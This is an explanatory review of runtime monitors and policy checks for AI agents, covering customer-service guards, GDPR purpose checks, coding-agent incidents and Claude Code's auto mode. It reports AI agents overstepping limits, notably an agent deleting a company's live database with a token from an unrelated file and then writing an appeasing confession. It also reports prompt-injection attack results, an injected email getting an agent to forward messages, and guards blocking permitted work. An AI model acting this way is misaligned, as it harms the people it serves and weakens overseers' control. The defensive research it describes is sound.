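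A shop rule that allows only one modification per order may explain part of this. The rule is stricter than the written policy, and it stopped 158 calls across the two guarded settings. In total, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls. Of these, 164 broke only rules stricter than the written policy, and another 72 failed because of a technical fault in handling prices. About one stop in seven therefore had no demonstrated basis in the written policy.

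The hints helped agents somewhat. Agents repeated the same call 30% of the time after a bare refusal and 22% of the time after a hint. With hints, the share of refused actions that later went through after the agent met the missing condition rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

Lean can also search for a correction. For 88 of 252 refusals caused by wrong values in a call, the search found a change and proved that the policy would allow it, in a median time of two milliseconds. Most of these changes sent a refund back to the original payment method. The search ran after the conversations had ended, so it is unknown how much it would have helped the agents.

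They also tested two other guards: ToolSafe, which checks individual calls and gives the agent feedback, and Progent, which applies symbolic limits to tool calls. Forbidden changes occurred in 1.6% of conversations with ToolSafe and 2.6% with Progent, compared with 2.0% with no guard. Neither difference was statistically significant, but violations were so rare without a guard that the test was unlikely to detect a moderate improvement.

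Differences of a few points in task success also call for caution because the simulated customers make mistakes. Barres and colleagues found a 40% error rate for the customers in the original retail tasks, including 12% with critical errors. The benchmark also contained wrong expected actions and ambiguities in all three domains, which Sierra, the company behind it, corrected in a later version, *𝜏³-Bench*.

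### Why a judge still flagged guarded conversations

The formal rules cover only part of each written policy, so Sankar and colleagues also used a language model to look for executed calls that broke the written policy. It flagged 9.7% of the unguarded conversations and 6.5% of those with LeanGuard and feedback. LeanGuard had allowed all 97 of the calls flagged in the second group.

Of those calls, 34 concerned behaviour for which the formal policy had no rule, such as handing customers over to a human too early. The judge also objected to the order in which agents handled a customer's requests, which the written policy does not regulate either.

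A larger number, 60 calls, concerned matters that the formal rules did cover. In 22 of these, LeanGuard had facts that the judge could not see, such as a record that a customer was abroad and needed roaming. The other 38 were disagreements about consent: LeanGuard held a matching confirmation, but the judge, which read only the dialogue, disagreed. (The remaining three calls only read data.)

Some of the disagreements about consent exposed a weakness, which is that LeanGuard can apply its rules correctly to a false record of what the customer approved. In this experiment, a separate call to a language model stood in for a confirmation screen and decided, mostly from the dialogue, whether the customer had agreed. It sometimes got this wrong, and in one case the approval it recorded left out the customer's limit on payment.

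The 6.5% mixes gaps in the rules with the judge's own mistakes, so it is not LeanGuard's miss rate against the written policy. The judge was also one of the five models under test. The zero counts only breaches of the rules that the researchers formalised.

### The cost of a read-only agent

Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a platform for attacking AI agents. Here the agents could read public data and the customer's own records but had no authority to change anything. Direct prompt injection, in which the malicious instructions come in the user's request, succeeded in 57.9% of cases without LeanGuard and 5.9% with it. For indirect attacks, which arrive through other data, the rate fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. However, the success rate on ordinary tasks with no attack also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

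| Domain | Benign success, unguarded | Benign success, guarded | Direct attack success, unguarded | Direct attack success, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Medical | 45.9% | 0.3% | 53.8% | 14.2% |

In finance, the guarded agent resisted every attack but completed no ordinary tasks. A monitor that halted a library agent as soon as it started would have the same effect, so this result shows little about how well LeanGuard separates good calls from bad ones.

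The agents failed 1,918 benign tasks with LeanGuard that they had completed without it. In 992 of them, all medical, LeanGuard blocked the agent from registering the patient. Another 810 needed a change for which the experiment had issued no authority or approval. Only 103 failed because LeanGuard lacked necessary data or could not determine what a call would do, as with general shell commands.

The fall to 12.5% is thus mainly due to the permissions the researchers withheld. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely need changes, the agents kept their success rate and resisted nearly all direct attacks. A shop that wants its agent to make exchanges must let it change orders, and can then expect less protection than the zeros in the table suggest.

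LeanGuard also cannot stop an agent from causing harm through what it says. In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard allowed no calls that changed data, but the agents misstated bills, gave manipulated diagnoses or asked for passport details under a false pretext.

### AgentSpec: trigger, condition and response

Writing rules in a proof language takes expertise. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a simpler form, in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is an attempt to transfer money, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or make the model reconsider.

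An AgentSpec rule acts only when its trigger and condition both match, so any action that no rule describes goes ahead. LeanGuard instead refuses any call that no permit covers. But the practical difference can be small. In each τ²-bench domain, a single permit covered all of the agent's own tools, so a forgotten requirement would have let a bad call through LeanGuard too.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent:

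| Agent | Result with hand-written rules |
|---|---|
| Household robot | Carried out no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories; success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26% |
| Self-driving car | Obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios |
| Programming agent | AgentSpec intercepted over 90% of the unsafe programs |

For the robot, one rule covered 96 of 250 hazardous scenarios. It blocked the agent from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet. Checking a rule's conditions took one to three milliseconds on average.

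The researchers wrote these rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results show what AgentSpec can do against known hazards. The rules for the programming agent also raised false alarms: the researchers inspected the 333 programs flagged and judged 58 harmless. Rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, were sometimes much too broad. One banned all pouring, even to water a plant.

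### Agent-C: making the model try again

LeanGuard and AgentSpec check a proposed call only once it is complete. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which works while the model is writing the call. If a call breaks a rule, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another. With open-weight models, it can delete the faulty call and resume from just before it. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities that this technique needs, so for their models Agent-C resubmits the whole prompt. After a set number of failed attempts, it records an error without running a forbidden call.

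Agent-C's rules can refer to the sequence of calls, their results and the current data. For instance, the agent may open an order only if it has successfully looked up the customer and the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C passes the rules, the trace and the proposed call to a solver, a program that searches for a way to make a set of logical statements all true. Agent-C rejects the call only if no continuation of the trace could satisfy the rules, which corresponds to the "violated" verdict in Bauer and colleagues' scheme.

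This lets Agent-C handle duties that the agent must fulfil later. Under the rule "close every file you open", the agent may open a file because it can still close it afterwards. If the agent tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C ends the session with an error, but it cannot make the model produce the call that closes it.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. With Agent-C, the agents followed the rules in every task. Without a guard, the open-weight Qwen3 models did so in 37.79% of tasks. With AgentSpec, for which the researchers wrote rules expressing the same policies, they did so in 82.27%. Stronger models also broke rules. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to refund a card payment to a customer's PayPal account, although the agent's instructions forbade this.

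The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5, according to the ICLR 2026 version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. But with the largest Qwen3 model, the checks lengthened an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds on average.

These gains are compatible with the retail losses under LeanGuard because the two studies measure success differently. Kamath and colleagues count a task as successful only if the agent also followed the rules, so a guard can turn a failure into a success by preventing a breach. Sankar and colleagues report the benchmark's score separately from compliance. The studies also differ in what they count as violations. Kamath and colleagues include opening an order before identifying the customer, while the 33 calls in the LeanGuard study include only those that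 changed data.

Agent-C's evidence of consent is weaker. In the tests, the agent recorded the customer's approval by calling an extra tool, so an agent that called the tool without asking the customer would still have satisfied the rule.

### A common format for the checks

LeanGuard, AgentSpec and Agent-C each have their own rule language, so a company that switches between them has to rewrite its policy. The built-in checks in large agent frameworks have the same problem. Microsoft (2026) announced a proposed common format, the *Agent Control Specification*, in June 2026, along with a tool for testing agents against a policy. The specification, which is still in public preview, defines when checks take place, what information they receive and which verdicts they can return. The rules can be written in existing policy languages such as Rego and Cedar.

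The specification provides for checks at eight points: at the start and end of a session, on the user's input and the final output, and before and after each call to the model or a tool. Each verdict may be to allow the action, allow it with a warning, deny it, refer it for approval or change its content, for example by removing private details. The host, which is the software that runs the agent, must carry out the verdict. If the evaluation fails, the verdict is to deny.

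In Microsoft's worked example, an agent may not email anyone outside the company. The company writes the rule once and has it checked before each tool call. Hosts written in Python and Node.js can then use the same files and reach the same verdict. Other companies may or may not adopt the format. 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents* describes a separate, vendor-neutral project with the same abbreviation, ACS.

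Microsoft's design stores nothing between checks, so the host must supply a complete snapshot each time, including any earlier tool calls and approvals that matter to the rule. This makes verdicts easy to reproduce, but each host must collect trustworthy evidence itself. If a shop allows one refund per order and its host leaves an earlier refund out of the snapshot, the Python and Node.js versions will both approve a second one.

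## Personal data: use only for the declared purpose

Whether a shop may use a customer's email address depends on what it wants the address for. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids them to process it further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Under this principle, known as purpose limitation, a shop that collected an address for order updates cannot simply start sending advertisements there.

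The ban has exceptions. Archiving in the public interest, research and statistics count as compatible, and Article 6(4) of the regulation lets an organisation assess whether some other new purpose is compatible with the original one. Another GDPR principle, data minimisation, limits personal data to what the purpose requires, so a mistake about the purpose also leads to mistakes about which data the shop may use. (The EU's AI Act has a different concept, "intended purpose", for the use a maker specifies for its system.)

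In conventional software, one piece of code sends order updates and another sends advertisements, and a lawyer can review each in advance. An agent that can send both decides in every conversation which to send, which data to pass on and what to write. The same agent can therefore comply with the GDPR in one conversation and break it in the next, with no change to its code, instructions or model. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, notes in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that one agent can serve several processing activities, and it expects organisations to design agents that use data only for the stated purpose.

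### Binding tools to purposes

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, present C-Trace, a monitor that checks an agent's messages and tool calls against four GDPR principles. Their running example is Shopper, a sample shopping agent published by OpenAI, to which they added a policy that gives each tool one purpose:

| Tool | Declared purpose | Data the purpose needs |
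|---|---|---|
| Look up a customer | Support | Email address, order number |
| Refund an item | Support | Email address, order number |
| Notify a customer | Support | Email address, order number |
| Order an item | Sales | Email address, order number |
| Send a marketing email | Marketing | Email address |

C-Trace turns each conversation into a trace with six kinds of event: user messages, assistant messages, tool calls, tool results, consents and erasures. It then labels the events with categories of personal data, such as email address or date of birth, and with purposes. A program called the extractor finds the categories by searching messages and tool arguments. The purposes come from the policy and from any further purpose the user states in a request. For example, if a customer asks for a refund, C-Trace labels the lookup that follows with the categories "email address" and "order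 number" and the purpose "support".

Write *C*(*e*) for the data categories of event *e* and Π(*e*) for its purposes. *D* is the set of declared purposes, and *N*(π) is the data that purpose π needs. *L* contains the purposes for which the shop relies on its legitimate interests, a legal basis that does not require consent. In Shopper, support is one of these. The four rules are:

| Principle | In symbols | In words |
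|---|---|---|
| Consent | ∀ *i*, *c* ∈ *C*(*e*ᵢ), π ∈ Π(*e*ᵢ) : processes(*e*ᵢ, *c*) ∧ π ∉ *L* ⇒ ∃ *j* < *i* : *e*ⱼ = Consent(π) | Consent for a purpose must come before any use of personal data for it, unless the purpose is in *L*. |
| Purpose limitation | ∀ *i*, π ∈ Π(*e*ᵢ) : π ∈ *D* | Every purpose of every event must be one the shop has declared. |
| Data minimisation | ∀ *i* : *e*ᵢ is a tool call ⇒ *C*(*e*ᵢ) ⊆ ⋃ *N*(π) for π ∈ Π(*e*ᵢ) | A tool call may carry only data that at least one of its purposes needs. |
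| Erasure | ∀ *i* < *j* : *e*ᵢ = Erasure(*s*) ⇒ ¬discloses(*e*ⱼ, *s*) | After person *s* has asked for erasure, no event may disclose that person's identifier. |

All four are safety properties, so a monitor that blocks events can enforce them.

These rules do not match the GDPR exactly. The purpose rule is stricter, because it blocks every undeclared purpose without assessing whether it is compatible with the declared one. The consent rule is looser, because it still allows use of the data after the customer has withdrawn consent. LeanGuard's "since" operator could express the missing condition that consent has not been withdrawn since it was given. The erasure rule prevents disclosure but does not show that the shop has deleted anything. Kahani and colleagues describe the rules as one reasonable reading of the GDPR that a shop can replace with its own.

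### The marketing email

Suppose a customer who has just received a refund writes that they agreed to marketing yesterday and would like to sign up with their email address. The shop has no record of that agreement.

1. The agent calls the marketing tool with the customer's address.
2. C-Trace intercepts the call and labels it with the category "email address" and the purpose "marketing".
3. Marketing requires consent, so C-Trace searches the earlier trace for a consent event with that purpose. It finds only a user message that mentions consent.
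4. C-Trace blocks the call before the tool runs. It removes the call from the trace that the agent works from, but keeps it in a separate audit trace with the name of the broken rule.

Only the shop's own consent mechanism, such as an opt-in form, can create a consent event. This is stronger evidence of consent than the LeanGuard experiment had. However, if the customer opted in yesterday, the shop must load that record into today's trace, or C-Trace will refuse a lawful email. An erasure event, by contrast, needs only a clear request in the chat.

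C-Trace can also remove unnecessary data from a call and check the call again. For instance, it could delete a date of birth from a refund lookup and let the rest through.

### Tests on four agents

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on Shopper and on agents for an airline, a hospital and a bank. All four used gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. They were configured to carry out requests without objecting, so that the results would reflect the monitor's performance and not the model's caution. Each agent went through 400 hostile conversations, 100 for each rule the user tried to make it break. Half were machine-written variations on a few requests, and half opened with text from public collections of hostile prompts. Each agent also had 100 ordinary conversations, including 50 in which customers volunteered sensitive details.

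Without a monitor, Shopper broke the consent rule in every conversation designed to make it do so. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects personal data in single messages, let 98% of these violations through because an email address looks the same whether or not its owner has agreed to marketing. With correct data labels, C-Trace let no violations through and blocked nothing in the ordinary conversations. This follows largely from the design, as with LeanGuard's zero.

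The researchers therefore also introduced errors into the data labels. In one test they deleted each category with a given probability, and in another they added categories that were not there. The table gives the worst result among the four agents. The middle columns show the share of violations that got through, counting only conversations in which the unmonitored agent committed one.

| Error rate | Consent | Purpose limitation | Data minimisation | Erasure | False positives |
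|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 28% | 0% | 24% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 53% | 0% | 45% | 60% | 54% |

At an error rate of 10%, at most 12% of violations got through and the false positive rate was at most 16%. Extraction errors weaken the consent rule because it applies only to events that carry personal data. If the extractor misses the address in a marketing email, C-Trace treats the email as containing no personal data and does not check for consent. Results may be worse with real extractors because they can fail in the same way every time, for example on an unfamiliar language.

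The zeros for purpose limitation occur because the purpose rule does not use data categories, and the researchers never introduced errors into the purpose labels. Even when they switched the rule off, at most 19% of the attempts to reuse data for an undeclared purpose succeeded, and none did in Shopper. An undeclared purpose usually has no consent either, so the consent rule blocked most of these attempts.

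### A permitted tool used for another end

Suppose that after a refund, Shopper uses its notification tool to write, "Your refund is on its way, and running shoes are 20% off this week." C-Trace labels the message "support" because the tool's purpose is support and the customer asked only about the refund. The advertisement then passes all four rules: support needs no consent, the shop has declared support as a purpose, the message uses only the email address and order number, and nobody has requested erasure.

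*A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) states that such a check requires a precise definition of purpose and a way to compare the intended purpose with what the program actually does. C-Trace has a definition, but for most events it makes the comparison only by looking up the tool's label.

Its tests could not measure how often this matters, because the program that counted violations relied on the same policy and trace. Kahani and colleagues also asked a language model to judge 251 of the violations from the text of the GDPR. The model agreed with the program on 88% overall but on only 71% of the consent violations. The researchers attribute the disagreement to uncertainty about when using a support channel for another purpose requires consent, which is also the question in the shoe advertisement example. This check could show that some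 counted violations were doubtful, but it did not cover the other hostile conversations, where the program could have missed violations.

A shop could close this gap by restricting notifications to fixed templates, but the agent could then no longer use that tool to answer an unusual question. Declaring a broad purpose such as "customer relations" could make the problem worse, because it covers both refunds and advertisements. The January 2026 *Tech futures* report from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists overly broad purposes among the risks of agents.

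### Purpose as part of a plan

Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, criticised purpose labels long before anyone attached them to AI agents' tools. Some earlier systems gave each job role a purpose, so anyone in a role labelled "treatment" could open medical records, including a doctor who was merely curious. The systems relied on someone already knowing which actions served which purpose, and offered no method for working it out.

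By their own definition, an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan to achieve that purpose as well as possible, even if the plan fails. They tested this on 187 people with versions of a story about a hospital whose staff may share records only for treatment. When an employee shared a record as part of a plan to treat the patient and the treatment failed, 95% said the employee had obeyed the rule. When the plan was to cut costs and the treatment happened to succeed, 71% said the employee had broken it. The stories described the plans explicitly, which may have led people to focus on them.

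To apply the definition, an auditor needs a model of the situation with states *s*, actions *a*, the probability *t*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that an action leads to state *s*′, and a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for how much the action serves the purpose. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards worth less. The value of taking action *a* and then acting as well as possible is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *t*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)

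where the sum runs over the possible next states and *V*(*s*′) is the value of the best action in *s*′. If a logged action has a lower value than the best one available, it was not for the purpose. The same holds for an action that adds nothing compared with stopping.

In their example, a physician takes an X-ray and sends it to his own private practice for analysis. Hospital rules allow this only for treatment, but the referral also earns him money. In the model, a diagnosis is worth 12. With probability 0.9, the X-ray is clear enough for him to diagnose at once. Otherwise, the practice's analysis leads to a diagnosis with probability 0.8.

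With γ = 0.9, if the X-ray is clear, an immediate diagnosis is worth 12, while sending the X-ray first delays the diagnosis by a step and reduces its value to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Sending it was therefore not for treatment, and the auditor has found a violation. If the X-ray is unclear, sending it is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 and stopping is worth nothing, so sending it fits a treatment plan. But a physician interested only in the fee would have sent it too, which Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability". An audit can prove that someone violated a purpose restriction, but they consider it practically impossible to prove compliance.

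### What each account catches

The two accounts lead to different verdicts when applied to Shopper. In the plan column, we assume a rule that the agent may use customer data only for support.

| Shopper's behaviour | Purpose as a label | Purpose as a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a marketing email without consent | Blocks | Flags |
| Adds an advertisement to a refund notice | Passes | Flags, if the model distinguishes this notice from a plain one |
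| Looks up the same order twice by mistake | Passes | Flags, although the agent had no improper purpose |
| Looks up an order for a refund and also to build a customer profile | Passes | Passes |

The plan account flags the advertisement because the notice would serve support just as well without it. It also flags the repeated lookup because it assumes perfect planning, which Tschantz and colleagues admit is unrealistic for people. Language models also take wasteful steps, so a monitor that enforced this account could block many harmless calls.

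The method of Tschantz and colleagues also takes far more time and work to apply. C-Trace adds a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, and a shop can write its policy in a few lines. Tschantz and colleagues needed up to 70 minutes, on a laptop of the time, for one audit of a simplified medical-records model with 16,250 states. Before the audit, someone has to build the model and score how much each action serves the purpose. Nobody has a complete list of actions for an agent that can write any sentence to any customer. The method was designed mainly for after-the-fact audits, where an investigator can focus on a few suspicious cases.

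Neither account catches the lookup with two purposes, because the refund alone justifies it. Tschantz, Datta and Wing acknowledged in an earlier report, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), that it can be hard to tell which purpose an action serves when someone pursues several at once. If the profiling happens in a later conversation, the shop can limit what the agent remembers. *Purpose IR* (2026) describes a compiler that lets an agent read detailed data during a task but keep only what the user's purpose authorises.

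An action can look normal even when improper use of personal data has influenced it. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that arranges meetings and may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. If it offers different times depending on whether a busy slot is a confidential interview or an ordinary meeting, it is using information outside its purpose, even though the user is free at every time offered. They require that two runs with the same request and the same free slots lead to the same offers, which is a hyperproperty.

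A single run can't violate this requirement, because a violation is a difference between two runs. Pandey and colleagues conclude that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will detect none of these violations, however capable it is. The monitor could instead block every offer once the assistant has read the reasons for the busy slots, but it would then also stop assistants that had ignored those reasons.

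## Coding agents: actions compared with what the user asked for

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live customer data of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. A coding agent writes, edits and runs software for a developer. PocketOS was using Cursor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the underlying model. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the sequence the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post on X:

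1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the software.
2. A login credential did not match, and the agent set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.
3. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to manage its web addresses.
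4. It sent Railway a single deletion request. Railway's system asked for no confirmation and deleted the volume, which held the live data.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, a Saturday, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began to rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as confirmed by both Railway (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*) and Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

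Mahmoud Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches Crane's on the token and the request but differs on other points. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the deletion had destroyed the recent backups. According to Abdelwahab, it had only made them look unavailable, and Railway kept further copies offsite.

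A coding agent's purpose comes from whatever the user has just asked it to do, whereas a shop can declare in advance what it uses personal data for. A check on the agent therefore has to work out what the request covers and compare each action with it. The agent at PocketOS, for example, made a deletion that nobody there had asked for.

### The agent's confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it should have asked first, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Many reports led with this confession. Futurism pointed out that Crane's account depends heavily on it and is therefore not wholly reliable.

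The model wrote the confession after the event, in answer to a question that implied fault, and Live Science notes that agents can produce text that appeases the user. No record can show whether the model had really "guessed" anything about staging. Monitors that read a model's reasoning while it works face a related problem. The trace is better evidence because it can show that the agent read a token from an unrelated file and sent a deletion request, and that no user message had mentioned deletion. All of this was available before Railway received the request, when a check could still have stopped it.

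The confession is also wrong about the rule it quotes. The rule forbade destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track changes to code, unless the user asked for them. The agent deleted the volume through a web request instead, so a monitor that enforced the rule literally would have allowed the deletion.

Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident for the same point and explains why adding more rules to an agent's instructions is a weak remedy. In one test it cites, models followed over 90% of instructions when given one and under 60% when given six. A coding agent's full instructions can exceed 15,000 words. The paper proposes a separate verifier that checks the agent's output against each rule.

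Developers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often write their rules in a file called CLAUDE.md. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines whether Claude Code has built-in controls that could enforce the security rules in these files. An automated classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of the security rules, and for 6.9% of those about authorisation and approval. Only about a third of its matches held up against human labels, so the true overall share is lower. A rule such as "never commit secrets" has no match because the permission settings check commands and file locations, not what a file contains.

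### Task alignment and action alignment

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, separate two things that a check on purpose has to establish. Task alignment means that the run as a whole serves an objective the user authorised. Action alignment means that each individual step does. Write *o* for the objective in the user's request, *O* for the set of objectives the agent may pursue at all, *T*ₜ₋₁ for the trace before step *t*, and *a*ₜ for the action the agent now proposes. The two conditions are

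task alignment: *o* ∈ *O* and *H*_run(*T*ₜ₋₁, *o*) = 1

action alignment: *H*_step(*a*ₜ, *T*ₜ₋₁, *o*) = 1

where each function *H* returns 1 if the run or the step serves the objective and 0 if it does not. The condition on the run covers only steps that have already happened. To stop a single disastrous action, a monitor therefore needs the condition on the step, which it can test before the action takes effect.

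A companion paper, *Position* (2026), gives an example close to the PocketOS case. An agent asked to fix a storage overflow deletes the production database. The agent is still working on the storage task, but asking for more space does not authorise that deletion. In another example, an agent asked to find out why one user cannot log in concludes that the password policy is to blame and starts changing the password rules for the whole organisation. This is a new objective that nobody approved.

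*Position* judges each step against the agent's current objective, which may no longer be the user's. The new password rules pass this single-step test because they serve the agent's new objective. Siu and colleagues therefore require both conditions, along with two others that concern who gave an instruction and where information may flow.

An action's content alone is not enough to decide whether it is justified. One of the researchers examined 45 actions that two security benchmarks treat as harmful, such as adding an outsider to a software project as an owner, and found an ordinary request that would justify each one. No one knows how to compute the functions *H* exactly. Siu and colleagues present them as ideals that real systems approximate with formal rules or a language model as judge, and they call accurate approximation an open problem.

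Coding agents fairly often go beyond what the user asked for, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested agents on harmless tasks in two versions, which differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated the limits, but did so in 17.1% of runs when it did not. Removing the statement raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points on every model the agents shared. Agents apparently respect stated limits but are worse at inferring unstated ones, and few users state limits in ordinary work. *SNARE* (2026) found overreach in 19.51% of tasks across 10,000 runs with four agents and five models. Its scenarios adapt to draw the behaviour out, so this is not the rate in everyday use.

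### Conseca: a new policy for each request

The formal policies for customer-service agents stay the same in every conversation. That suits a shop with a few dozen tools and a written rulebook, but a general-purpose agent receives requests that no rulebook covers. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, Google, 2025) proposes Conseca, a system that writes a new policy for every request.

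When the user makes a request, a language model receives it together with the documentation of the agent's tools and some trusted context, meaning information that an outsider is unlikely to have tampered with. In the prototype, this includes the user's name, the email addresses on the system and the names of files and folders, but not the contents of emails or files. The model then writes a rule for each tool, with a reason that a person can read. In one example, Alice asks the agent to fetch her unread work emails and answer any that are urgent:

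| Tool | Allowed? | Condition | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send email | Yes | The sender is Alice, the recipient has a work address and the subject contains "urgent" | Urgent emails need a response |
| Delete email | No | None | The task involves no deletion |

From then on, an ordinary program checks each proposed command against the rules, without using a language model, and always gives the same verdict for the same command. If it refuses a command, it returns the reason so that the agent can try something else.

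Tsai and Bagdasarian tested this on 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files or removing duplicates, with an agent running on an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that banned every change. Some tasks failed under Conseca because it refused steps that were not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the agent then got stuck.

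They also put an email in the mailbox from an employee who asked the reader to forward all messages about urgent security problems. Without a policy, the agent forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca allowed the forwarding in just one task, where the user had told the agent to do whatever the urgent emails asked. The ban on deletion did not stop the forwarding. The researchers acknowledge that this is a small demonstration on tasks they invented.

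They name two fundamental limits. The first is that a policy can be no better than the model's understanding of what the user wants, what is socially normal and which steps the task needs. In the example above, Conseca will block an ordinary reply to a colleague's urgent message with the subject line "Server down", because the reply will not contain the word "urgent". The second is that the model writing the policy can use only trusted context. If the user writes "do what my manager's email asks", the model has to specify which actions are acceptable without being allowed to read the email.

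Conseca also checks each action independently of earlier ones, so it could not enforce a limit such as the library's one email a day.

The check gives consistent verdicts only while the policy stays the same. In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025), Gong, Li and colleagues had a language model write policies for the same function several times, using the setting that should make its output most repeatable. On a scale where 1 means identical, the policies had an average similarity of 0.76, or 0.60 when the researchers compared their meaning. Two users with the same request could therefore get different permissions.

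Gong and colleagues instead write the policies during development, with separate rules for each purpose a function might serve. If a file deletion is meant to clear temporary files, it must stay within a temporary folder. If it is meant to remove a particular file, the user must have named that file. Developers can review and correct these rules before they are used. But when a request arrives, a language model still has to decide which purpose applies. The agents' success on their tasks also fell by 9.33%.

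### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. With so many to click through, people stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered any Python program, which in practice permits almost anything.

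Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with an automatic check in three tiers:

1. Claude Code allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions that the user's own settings permit. It suspends very broad permissions, such as the one for any Python program, while auto mode is on.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse them in git.
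3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the action. This includes shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model answers only yes or no to whether an action should be blocked, with an instruction to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the model answers yes, it receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. This slower, more expensive stage therefore runs only for the few actions that look dangerous.

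The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes everything the agent has written in its own words, because the agent might argue that an action is safe or that the user has implicitly approved it, and such arguments can persuade a language model. It also removes the results of tool calls, because they could contain text from outsiders.

Anthropic tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on real cases of overreach when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but without the user's messages it could not compare an action with the user's purpose, and it blocked things that the user had plainly asked for.

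Without access to tool results, the classifier can lack information it needs to judge an action. For example, if the agent asks to cancel "job abc123" on a shared computer, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, even if the action is related to the user's goal. For example, "Clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion of branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order to go ahead.

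The classifier first checks each action against more than twenty rules about what to block. These cover irreversible loss, weaker security, contact with untrusted services and changes that affect other people's work. The classifier then considers a short list of exceptions and, finally, what the user asked for. It has to judge the real effect of a command, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents.

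When an agent delegates part of its work to a second agent, that agent receives the instruction as though a user had written it, so anything in the instruction would look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instruction before the handover, while the user's own words are still available for comparison.

After a refusal, the agent is told why and instructed to look for a safer approach rather than try to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks the user to step in. If no user is present, the session ends.

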